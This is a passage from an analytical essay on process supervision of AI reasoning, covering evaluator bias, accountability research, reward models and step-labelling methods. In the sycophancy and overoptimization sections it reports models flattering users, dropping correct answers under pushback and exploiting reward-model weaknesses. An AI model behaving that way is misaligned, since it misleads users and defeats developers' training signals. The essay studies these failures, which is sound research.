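Evaluators might also favour the methods of their own culture or profession. *Culture and systems of thought* (2001) argued that East Asians tend to think more holistically, attending to the whole field and using formal logic less, while Westerners rely more on categories and rules. If such differences are real and stable, labellers from one culture could mark down reasoning that is common in another.

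*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) tested this theory on students in four studies. In the first, participants learned to classify imaginary animals by a rule, such as whether an animal had at least three of five features. East Asian students made more mistakes than European Americans when the rule conflicted with their memory of similar animals, but the two groups did equally well when everyone had to rely on memory. This study included only 28 East Asians, divided between the two conditions.

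In the second study, participants compared an object with two groups of similar objects. The object shared a single feature with one group and resembled the other overall. When asked which group the object was most similar to, European Americans followed the single feature 69% of the time and East Asians 41%, with 18 people in each sample. When asked which group it belonged to, European Americans and East Asians both mostly followed the single feature.

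*Do Americans Have a Preference for Rule‐Based Classification?* (Murphy, Bosch and Kim, 2017) reports a different result with the same kind of task. In five experiments, American participants consistently preferred overall similarity. In a sixth, Korean students mostly used a rule when asked to classify and similarity when asked to judge similarity. Murphy and colleagues concluded that Americans have no general preference for classifying by rule. The finding from the second study is therefore a poor guide to how a labeller will judge reasoning.

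The third study comes closest to measuring how people mark down valid reasoning because its content is unfamiliar. Participants rated how convincing they found arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all penguins have ulnar arteries." Replacing penguins with eagles does not change the logic, but Korean students found arguments about typical examples more convincing than arguments about unusual ones. European Americans did not show this effect in the first ten arguments, but in the last ten, when everyone had seen both kinds, all the groups showed it to the same extent. An unusual subject could therefore make a valid argument less convincing to people in every group, though they were rating how convincing it was, not whether it was valid.

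#### The same accuracy with different mistakes

In the fourth study, Norenzayan and colleagues asked 99 Korean and 87 European American students whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Some valid arguments had unbelievable conclusions. For example, if everything made from plants is healthy and cigarettes are made from plants, it follows that cigarettes are healthy. They reported that the believability of the conclusion influenced the Korean students more than the European American students, but only for valid arguments.

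Unsworth and Medin, in *Cultural Differences in Belief Bias Associated with Deductive Reasoning?* (2005), reanalysed the data. They noticed that Koreans were less willing overall to call arguments valid, so they averaged the share of valid arguments each group accepted with the share of invalid ones it rejected.

| Conclusion | Students | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected | Average |
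|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unbelievable** | Korean | 62.9% | 90.5% | 76.7% |
| **Unbelievable** | European American | 76.7% | 83.9% | 80.3% |
| **Believable** | Korean | 86.9% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| **Believable** | European American | 92.0% | 73.0% | 82.5% |

The averages did not differ significantly between the groups, either here or for abstract arguments. Unsworth and Medin therefore found no evidence that Koreans had a stronger belief bias. They say the difference in willingness to say "valid" may be interesting in its own right, but that its cause is unclear.

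If the students were labelling steps, the Korean students would reject valid steps more often and the European American students would accept invalid ones more often, even though neither group was better at logic. A developer who recruited only one group would get labels that leaned toward one kind of mistake, and might take that for a property of the reasoning.

Norenzayan and colleagues point out that formal reasoning is not always better. They note that people who rely on memory of similar cases can outperform people who keep following a rule that is only partly reliable, although nobody had tested whether East Asians would do better in that situation.

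None of these experiments asked people to label an AI model's steps. The claim that labellers from different professions would judge steps differently also rests mostly on argument. To solve dy/dx = ky, a physicist may treat dy and dx as separate quantities, write dy/y = k dx, and integrate both sides. A labeller trained in pure mathematics might mark the missing justification as an error. Reports on step labels usually describe the annotators by their qualifications. *Beyond the First Error* used annotators with bachelor's or graduate degrees, and ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. These qualifications are evidence that the annotators know the subject, but they don't show which valid methods the annotators were taught to distrust.

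### The case for requiring familiar forms

Evaluators have good reason to prefer familiar reasoning, because they can check it faster and are more likely to notice mistakes in it. They can also often allow an unfamiliar method and ask for it to be explained in familiar terms. For example, a marker who knows only long multiplication could follow 48 × 52 = 50² − 2² if the pupil added a line explaining the difference-of-squares rule.

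Excessive leniency is also a serious problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that current models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones. Stopping at the first error makes this imbalance worse, since a solution that first goes wrong at step seven provides six accepted steps and only one rejected step. An evaluator who became more open to unfamiliar reasoning without learning to check it might accept more errors.

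Rejecting an unverified step can be the right decision even if the step is probably valid. Suppose it is valid with probability p, accepting it when it is invalid would cost C, and rejecting it when it is valid would cost B. Rejection has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C > p × B, or p < C / (B + C).

If accepting an invalid step in a drug dose calculation would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a valid one, the evaluator should reject any step she thinks is less than 90% likely to be valid. She could sensibly reject a step she thinks is 80% likely to be valid, but recording it as wrong would misstate her belief that it is probably valid.

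The difference between a step that is wrong and one the labeller cannot follow matters when her labels become training data. Suppose she finds 100 steps she knows are wrong and another 100 she cannot follow, of which 90 are valid. If she marks all 200 "incorrect", 45% of those labels are on valid steps. A process reward model trained on them learns to give low scores to both groups. If she had used separate labels, a developer could have kept the 100 confirmed errors for training and sent the other 100 steps to someone who knew the method.

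Several of the procedures described above use merged labels. The Monte Carlo method records "the model could not finish from here" as "incorrect". The fourth cultural study told students to circle YES only if they judged that the conclusion could be derived, and NO otherwise, so a cautious student who was unsure gave the same answer as one who was confident that the argument was invalid. This makes it impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the Korean students applied a higher standard of certainty or more often mistook valid arguments for invalid ones.

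DeepSeek's language reward shows one advantage of scoring correctness and readability separately. The researchers could remove the readability reward and measure how much it had lowered performance. With a single score for both, they would have needed new verdicts to run that test. A merged score also gives a model less useful guidance. When a valid step scores low because the evaluator could not follow it, the model could raise its score by explaining the step more fully or by abandoning the method, and the score does not favour explaining.

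## Why a known evaluator breeds conformity, in people and in trained models

A model that loses reward whenever it uses a certain method may stop using that method. People can react similarly when they know what their evaluator wants. Most laboratory studies of process accountability provide little evidence about this, because the experimenters left the evaluator's views unstated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock centred his theory of accountability on whether people know their evaluator's views.

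### Three responses to accountability

Tetlock assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can. If someone has to justify her opinion to an evaluator whose views she already knows, the easiest course is to adopt those views. She can then find an acceptable position without weighing the arguments.

A person who doesn't know her audience's views can't conform to them. She has to prepare for objections from any side, so she looks for weaknesses in her own reasoning before anyone else can point them out. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism.

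The third response occurs when she has already committed to a position. Changing her mind would make her look weak or inconsistent, so she concentrates on finding reasons why she was right. Tetlock and his colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

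People can combine these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might guess its opinion and move towards it while also preparing for criticism, and end up with a complex view near the middle.

### An experiment on four political issues

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions on 325 people. Participants considered four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

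The experimenters promised one group complete anonymity. They told everyone else to expect to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of these people learned nothing about their partner's views. Others learned that the partner was consistently liberal, for example in favour of the nuclear freeze and against the death penalty, or consistently conservative.

The experiment also varied the order of the tasks. In half the conditions, people wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and in the other half they did so afterward. Everyone knew about the audience before starting either task. The instructions described the written thoughts as confidential, but the partner would see the ratings.

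Trained coders scored the thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person would score 3, for recognising two considerations without connecting them. To score 5, someone had to draw some connection, such as explaining how the answer depends on whether one takes the victim's or the criminal's point of view. The score measures how a person's reasons fit together, so people on either side of an issue can score high or low.

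The table gives the average complexity of the thoughts and the average political attitude, also on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity (thoughts first) | Complexity (ratings first) | Attitude (thoughts first) | Attitude (ratings first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| **Unknown views** | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
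| **Liberal** | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| **Conservative** | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience thought in more complex ways than every other group. They scored 0.49 points higher than people with no audience, compared with gains of 0.10 for people facing a liberal audience and 0.20 for those facing a conservative one. Knowing the audience's views removed most of the benefit of accountability, but it did not make people's thinking simpler than that of people with no audience. Even the highest average, 2.05, is well below the score for clearly seeing two sides of an issue.

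Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already rated the policies. They wrote less complex thoughts if they expected to justify themselves, whoever the audience was. People with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts whether they rated the policies before or after writing, so committing to a position in private was not enough to cause the effect.

#### Why people moved towards their audience

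People who first wrote down their thoughts moved 0.69 points towards a liberal partner and 0.43 points towards a conservative one, compared with people who had no audience. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the second shift was smaller because most participants were liberal and surrounded by other liberals.

People who rated the policies first did not shift significantly, even though they also knew their partner's views. If agreeing with the audience were a reflex, they should have shifted just as much. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that people used the writing time to imagine how their partner saw the issue, which made the partner's arguments more prominent in their own thinking.

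The confidential notes support this explanation. People who expected a liberal partner wrote an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, while those who expected a conservative wrote 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers controlled for these numbers, the shift in attitudes became smaller but did not disappear. However, the experiment did not directly measure perspective-taking, so some people may have decided to agree and then used the time to find reasons.

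People facing a conservative partner wrote about as even a mixture of liberal and conservative thoughts as people facing a partner whose views were unknown, which the simple theory does not predict. The group was mostly liberal, so a conservative was a known critic, and preparing to meet a critic makes people think of arguments they would not otherwise consider. A known audience may narrow a person's thinking most when it already agrees with her.

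### When accountability improves judgment

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps, he said, only when people respect the audience, do not know its views, and do not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

In their review *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) conclude that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in the particular result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

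More careful thought can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict another student's average grade. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis a few times a month and described himself as cheerful. Irrelevant facts shouldn't change people's predictions, but they usually make them less extreme. This effect was stronger in students who expected to justify their predictions.

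Those students also responded more to useful additional facts. Accountability made them use more of the information without making them better at telling which of it mattered. An evaluator who took broad reasoning as a sign of quality would have rewarded this mistake.

Research on auditors suggests that the task also matters. Bagley (2007), in *Evaluation Apprehension*, reviews experiments in which auditors expected a superior with unknown preferences to examine their work. Tan and Kao (1999) found that this expectation made no difference on a simple audit task, where extra effort could achieve little. On a complex task, it helped auditors with both knowledge and problem-solving ability, but also those with little of either, which suggests that effort can partly make up for missing skill.

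### Copying the evaluator's method

The 1989 experiment measured agreement with an audience's opinions. For process supervision, it matters more whether people also copy the way their evaluator reasons. Auditing provides some evidence, because auditors usually know what their superiors prefer.

In a study by Turner (2001) that Bagley describes, auditors judged whether a client could collect the money its customers owed. Those whose reviewer favoured relying on the client's explanations examined less evidence and let those explanations guide their search. Auditors whose reviewer favoured scepticism, or had no stated preference, examined more. Wilks (2002) found that auditors who knew a partner's opinion about whether a company could stay in business reached a similar conclusion and also evaluated the individual pieces of evidence in line with that opinion.

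These effects do not always appear. In two other studies in Bagley's review, a client's pressure to reduce fees changed auditors' plans, but the partner's preferences had no significant effect. When evaluators want different things, people may follow whichever has more influence over their work.

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied conformity to a method among employees of several advertising agencies. Each person privately judged 12 advertisements, received market research about them, and then predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some participants expected to be held accountable for their predictions. Brown compared the predictions with the research and with the private judgments to estimate how much weight each person gave to each source.

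When they were accountable, research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to favour quantitative analysis, gave the market research more weight. Accountable creative staff, whose department values empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Each group moved towards the method that its colleagues and supervisors would respect, although everyone had the same task. Accountable participants were also more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

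In the same experiment, accountable participants relied more on their own judgment when the research was a poor guide to what consumers would like. Brown's result therefore shows that conformity changed how much people trusted each method, but they could still notice when one was failing.

People can also resist conforming to an evaluator's known opinion if they care enough about being right. In another experiment, psychologists primed some participants to focus on getting along with others and some on accuracy. Everyone then made a business decision after learning which solution a member of their group favoured. That solution was a poor one. Participants who had been primed for accuracy and had to explain their decision to this person made better decisions than all the other groups. The others tended to conform, including those who were primed for accuracy but did not have to explain themselves.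 Knowing the evaluator's opinion may therefore do less harm when people have a separate reason to get the answer right.

### From a known audience to a repeated reward

Models will also conform if an evaluator's rewards contain information about its standard and training changes a model in whatever direction increases its reward. Repeated training with one evaluator will then move the model towards that standard, including any part of it that is wrong or narrow.

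Neither premise depends on how people behave, so the accountability experiments are not evidence that models conform. They do suggest what to look for in models, such as whether a model copies its evaluator's methods as well as its opinions.

The usual training formula shows why a model does not need to know who its evaluator is. In the form given by Yang and colleagues in their survey of training beyond human supervision, the update to a model is the average, over problems q and responses a, of

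Â(q, a) × ∇ log π(a | q).

Here π(a | q) is the probability that the model gives response a to problem q, and ∇ log π(a | q) is the change to the model that would make this response more likely. The advantage Â(q, a) measures how far the reward was above or below a baseline, such as the group average described earlier. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The evaluator affects the update only through the reward.

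Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of valid solutions that use long multiplication but only 60% of valid solutions that use the difference of squares. After 20 verdicts on each method, the observed gap would typically be about 35 percentage points, give or take 12, so the preference would be fairly clear. Training uses far more verdicts. On average, each update would favour long multiplication, even if nothing in the model represented the evaluator or its preference.

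Hiding the evaluator does not work for a model as it does for a person. A participant who knows nothing about her audience has to imagine several possible critics, which makes her reasoning more complex. A hidden evaluator's preferences still shape a model through the rewards it receives. To recreate an unknown audience, a developer would have to make the preferences themselves harder to predict, for instance by changing evaluators.

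In the experiments with faulty reward rules described earlier, the model stopped exploiting a rule that applied only half the time, which is indirect evidence that predictability matters.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

Fear does not clearly explain conformity in people, so the fact that a model need not fear disapproval may matter less than it seems. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants were more nervous, but those with more social anxiety did not shift further towards their audience. In Bagley's experiment with 136 auditors, being accountable to several people at once made them more apprehensive but had no detectable effect on how well they did a complex task.

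The effects also differ in how long they last. Tetlock and colleagues measured people's attitudes once, before a single conversation, and someone who moved towards a liberal partner could have moved back the next day. Training changes the model itself, so a habit it learns from one evaluator can affect its answers to people who have no connection to that evaluator and may have different preferences.

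Process supervision also exposes more of the reasoning to judgment. The discussion partner in the experiment would hear people's justifications but never see their private notes, whereas a step evaluator scores the model's written reasoning directly. If people's confidential thoughts shifted when only their stated opinions would be judged, we might expect a stronger effect when the reasoning itself is rewarded. The comparison is uncertain, however, because a model's written steps need not match the computation that produces its answer.

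Tetlock's third response has a looser parallel in trained models. People who had already stated their opinions became more one-sided because backing down would have been embarrassing. A model has no reputation to protect, but a reward can still discourage it from correcting an error. The rule that counts every step after the first error as incorrect would do this, because it would count the correction as incorrect too.

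### Agreeing with the user

The best-known evidence of conformity in language models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Tetlock and Mellers also use the word for a danger in intelligence agencies, where analysts who depend on politicians' approval may shift their views to support a flawed policy.

Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. Sharma and colleagues also analysed people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic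 answer over a correct one.

Raters reward agreement, which plausibly teaches the model to look for the user's opinion in the conversation and repeat it. However, some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on human writing probably contributed. Optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

A later incident also suggests that the reward contributes to sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes, so the incident cannot show how much of the problem the new reward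 caused.

Sycophancy resembles the 1989 experiment in that the model can read the user's opinion and move towards it. But here the known audience is the user, while the evaluator is whoever supplied the rewards during training. By rewarding agreement, someone who opposed the death penalty could train a model to agree with users who support it.

The evidence of sycophancy also concerns what models say more than how they reason. A model can solve a problem by a sound method and then change its answer because the user objects. It can also disagree with the evaluator while using the evaluator's favourite method. Sycophancy therefore does not show that process supervision has narrowed a model's reasoning.

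### Adapting to one judge

Better evidence would come from training a model with one judge and then scoring its work with a second judge as well. If both scores rise, the model has learned something that the judges agree on. If only the first judge's score rises, the model has adapted to features that only that judge rewards.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its scores. They then used the smaller models to select another model's responses or to train that model. As optimisation went on, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose at first and then fell.

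The small reward models helped improve the responses at first, because their scores partly matched those of the large one. They stopped helping once the responses exploited the differences between the scores. A larger reward model or more training data allowed the responses to improve further before this happened.

Gao and colleagues scored complete responses to instructions, and they treated another model's scores as the correct ones. Their experiment shows how optimisation can make the score a model is trained on diverge from the score it is meant to improve. It does not show how large the gap would be for reasoning steps, or whether the smaller models applied a narrow standard or made scattered errors that the optimisation found.

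Yang and colleagues warn that the gap could become harder to notice when a model and its evaluator learn from each other. Both might seem to improve while performance by independent criteria stagnated or declined. This risk follows from the same reasoning, since an evaluator that has adapted to the model is no longer a separate check on it.

A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the preference that the model learned from the first. If both judges learned from people who knew only long multiplication, a model trained by one would also score well with the other.

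### Losing methods without learning errors

A model could also become narrower while its solutions all remain correct. If an evaluator always accepts valid steps but scores one method slightly higher than another, the model can stop using the lower-scoring method.

A simple model of training shows how a small preference could have this effect. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Yang and colleagues include such a penalty, multiplied by a coefficient β, in one of their standard training objectives. If a model could choose freely between methods and trained until it reached the best possible balance, the share of each method would be proportional to

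original share × exp(average reward / β).

Suppose the model initially uses long multiplication and the difference of squares equally often, and both always give the right answer. A step evaluator gives long multiplication an average reward of 0.95 and the difference of squares 0.85. With a penalty of β = 0.1, training raises the share of long multiplication from 50% to 73%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, the share rises to more than 99%.

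A reward for correct answers would give both methods the same score, so in this idealised case their shares would not change. Real training, however, updates the model from a limited number of solutions, so one method can become more common by chance, and training usually stops before reaching the best balance. The calculation shows why a preference that looks negligible in the scores can still noticeably change the model.

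*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained to imitate good responses with models that also received reinforcement learning from a reward model based on human preferences. The models that received reinforcement learning handled new types of input better, but their outputs were substantially less varied.

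That result concerns tasks such as summarising, and it measures variety in the text. This may not match variety in method, since solutions can word the same method differently or use similar wording for different ideas. The training also did not reward individual steps. The finding makes a similar loss of variety in reasoning more plausible, but it does not show whether process supervision causes one.

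A direct test would start with one model and a set of problems that have several known methods. Researchers would train one copy with step rewards from a single evaluator and another with rewards for correct answers, then count how often each copy used each method. They would need the second copy because any reward can make a model repeat what has worked before. If the step-trained copy stopped using more methods, especially valid ones that its evaluator scored lower, the evaluator's preferences would be the likely cause.

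A model that stops using slow or error-prone methods has improved, and a consistent style may help people who read its work. Losing a method matters when it would solve problems that the favoured one cannot. Researchers could test for this by giving both copies new problems that suit the discarded method and checking whether the step-trained copy still finds it.

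## Ways to rely less on the evaluator's idea of good reasoning

A developer who doubts an evaluator's standard can look for other evidence about a reasoning step. In the forecasting tournament, researchers chose measures of people's reasoning process that had predicted accuracy in earlier years. In AI training, the evidence usually comes from the final answer.

### Labelling steps from final answers

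Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by having a language model, the completer, finish the solution from that step several times. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls each attempt a rollout. The earlier examples used "hard" labels, which count a step as correct if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer. A "soft" label is the share of attempts that do.

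Somebody still has to know the answer, but nobody has to know what a good step looks like. Suppose a completer that is bad at working with squares makes eight attempts from each of three first steps:

| First step | Valid? | Successful attempts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **48 × 52 = 48 × 50 + 48 × 2** | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| **48 × 52 = 50² + 2²** | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
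| **48 × 52 = 50² − 2²** | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | Incorrect |

The second step passes because in two of the attempts the completer notices that the product must be below 2,500 and corrects the sign. The third fails because the completer miscalculates every time. The labels now depend on what the completer can do rather than on an evaluator's standard, so a completer with a narrow range of methods produces labels that favor steps those methods can finish.

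Making eight attempts from every step of a sixteen-step solution takes 128 completions. The OmegaPRM project reduced this with a binary search, which tests the middle step and then continues in the half that must contain the first error. That takes about four tests, or 32 completions. The search relies on attempts no longer succeeding once the solution has gone wrong, but they can still succeed if the completer can repair the error.

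Xie and colleagues show both kinds of mistake in a process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels. The model gave only 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23, and it gave 89 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

#### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with a judge model. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and a third on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives each model's average F1 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first error in a solution, and the share of problems solved when the model picked one of eight solutions.

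| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monte Carlo** | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| **Judge model** | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| **People** | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. But they were for a different set of solutions, so only the first two rows isolate the effect of the labels.

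The Monte Carlo model had the best F1 of the three on school problems. But on OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained model and 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. We would expect this if the completer often could not finish hard problems, because many sound steps would then be labeled "incorrect".

The last column reverses the order, but the differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers solved 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues also argue that this test favours reward models that fail to detect bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. They looked at ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. A model trained on an older set of Monte Carlo labels located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

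Unlike approval rates, Monte Carlo scores also estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same difficulty several times. If the scores over a sound four-step solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.22, although the solution's estimated chance of success after the last step is 90%. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last score.

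#### Keeping labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and the judge placed the first error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on these solutions found errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered dataset without human judgments of steps, reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 56.5 of a model trained on human labels.

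The filter works if the two methods usually label steps correctly and make different mistakes. Suppose each labels a certain kind of step correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on the right label 64% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time, so 94% of the labels the filter keeps are right.

The same filter can make the labels worse when the method is unfamiliar. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of valid steps that use the method, and the completer fails to finish from 66% of them. If their errors are independent, both reject 46% of the steps and both accept 10%. The filter keeps only the labels they agree on, and 82% of those are wrong, compared with 70% for the judge alone. The judge and completer might also make the same mistakes, since Zhang and colleagues used models from the same family for both.

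#### Cleaning noisy labels

Other researchers keep the doubtful labels and try to repair them. *SCAN* (2025) treats Monte Carlo labelling as a problem of learning from noisy data, and Xie and colleagues extended this approach in 2026. They had a language model judge whether each successful attempt succeeded by revising the step under test, and counted the attempt as a failure if it did. In the example above, this would label 50² + 2² "incorrect".

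The second stage is the noise-aware training described earlier, in which the reward model's score replaces a label when the two differ greatly. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after noise-aware training.

Most of the improvement came from catching errors. On Omni-MATH, the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error rose from 12.9% to 32.9%, while the share of sound solutions it accepted rose only from 54.6% to 61.9%. On OlympiadBench, the share of sound solutions it accepted barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%. Xie and colleagues intended the second stage to keep sound steps from being rejected when the completer could not finish the solution from them, but on hard problems the final model still rejected about four in ten sound solutions.

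This second stage depends on the first leaving few errors, but the paper's own comparison with human labels makes that doubtful. After the first correction, the labels matched the human labels on 67% to 71% of steps, depending on the models used. Some mismatches may be human mistakes, but this is still a lot of disagreement for a procedure that treats the reward model's confidence as a sign of a bad label.

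When choosing from eight solutions to each problem, the final model got 75.9% of problems right, compared with 75.8% for taking the most common answer. Xie and colleagues used reward models with at most 7 billion parameters and did not test them in reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding progress

A hard Monte Carlo label doesn't reflect how much a step changed the chance of success. Xiong and colleagues point out that a step raising the chance from 10% to 50% gets the same label as one lowering it from 60% to 55%. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal, Fisch and colleagues proposed rewarding the change itself.

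They measured the change with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the reward is

Q + α × A,

where Q is the original model's chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets how much progress counts. In their description, the prover is the original model with n attempts and an answer check that picks out any success, so its chance is 1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ.

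With four attempts, the first step in the example raises the prover's chance from 34% to 94%, and the second lowers it from 97% to 96%. If α is 1, the first step's reward is 1.09 and the second's is 0.53. Setlur and colleagues reported that searching for solutions was over 8% more accurate with reward models trained to predict progress than with outcome reward models. They also reported that in reinforcement learning, accuracy improved by more than 6% and the models needed five to six times fewer samples.

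This definition can reward a step that looks pointless, such as writing the sum from 1 to 100 in reverse below the original. The step earns a high reward if the prover can use it to reach 5,050. The reward therefore depends on the choice of prover, because the step does not help one that cannot use the trick or one that always finds the sum without it.

A step can also make progress without being valid. For example, stating the correct answer without any argument raises the chance of success to nearly 100%. Invalid steps lose reward only when they make a correct answer less likely, so a model could still learn to guess correct answers and justify them poorly.

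### Formal proof checking

In mathematics, a developer can replace the evaluator's judgment of validity with a program. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small core program verifies that every inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. It accepts a proof that uses unfamiliar methods as readily as a standard one if each inference is valid. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues group a proof checker's acceptance of a proof with game results as rewards that come from an environment, though people may still have created the rules.

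AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning with Lean as its checker, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. This translation is the main step that Lean can't check, because it verifies a proof of the formal statement but not whether that statement matches the intended problem.

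A mistake in translating a problem into Lean can make the problem trivial. Suppose someone wants a theorem about real numbers whose square is 1 but types x² = −1. No real number meets that condition, so Lean would accept a proof that every such x equals 7. Subtraction can cause subtler errors because Lean's natural numbers include no negatives. With those numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean.

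Somebody who understands both the question and the formal language therefore has to compare the question with its formal statement. This is usually a smaller job than checking a long proof, and it doesn't require knowing the method of the proof. But a formal proof checker doesn't assess whether a step was worth taking or whether a reader could follow it. It checks only the formal proof, so an informal solution written alongside could contain a gap that the formal one fills. And no one can use it for a medical diagnosis until someone has expressed the relevant medical knowledge as axioms, and most of the dispute would then be about those axioms.

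### Helping and checking the evaluator

When no program can check the reasoning, a developer can try to give the evaluator more knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, which gave the critic examples with known errors. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

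CriticGPT sometimes reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent problems. So the evaluator still had to know enough to reject a bad critique.

A critic mainly helps reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. A reviewer who already suspects an unfamiliar method may become more certain that it is wrong if the critic reports a fault that doesn't exist. A critic could also explain why the method works, but training that rewards finding bugs does little to encourage such explanations.

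#### Asking for the fault

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses the problem of evaluators inventing flaws. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find flaws in written proofs and give each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It first rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores, but a verifier can earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while describing flaws that aren't there.

The researchers therefore trained a second evaluator, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. After they added its verdicts to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. The final system, using a lot of computation, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

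Requiring an evaluator to name a specific fault can make it harder to reject a valid method. The marker who knows only long multiplication could call 50² − 2² irrelevant, but she could not name a false statement in it, so a meta-verifier that understood elementary algebra would overturn her verdict. This check protects valid methods only if the second evaluator knows more than the first, or if checking a claimed fault is easier than judging the method. In the Putnam case, experts could assess the finished proofs, so someone outside the loop could confirm that the system had improved.

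Gadetsky and colleagues instead relied only on a language model's own estimates of errors, without known answers. When they used the resulting process reward model as a reward in reinforcement learning, models exploited its weaknesses less often and less severely than those of a reward model trained on correct labels for the same data. One small model was 4% more accurate when trained with this reward than when rewarded for correct answers.

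This surprising result suggests that accurate labels alone do not make a reward hard to exploit. But the training still depends on an evaluator's idea of good reasoning, which is now whatever unwritten standard the language model learned from its own training.

### Different evaluators and the option not to judge

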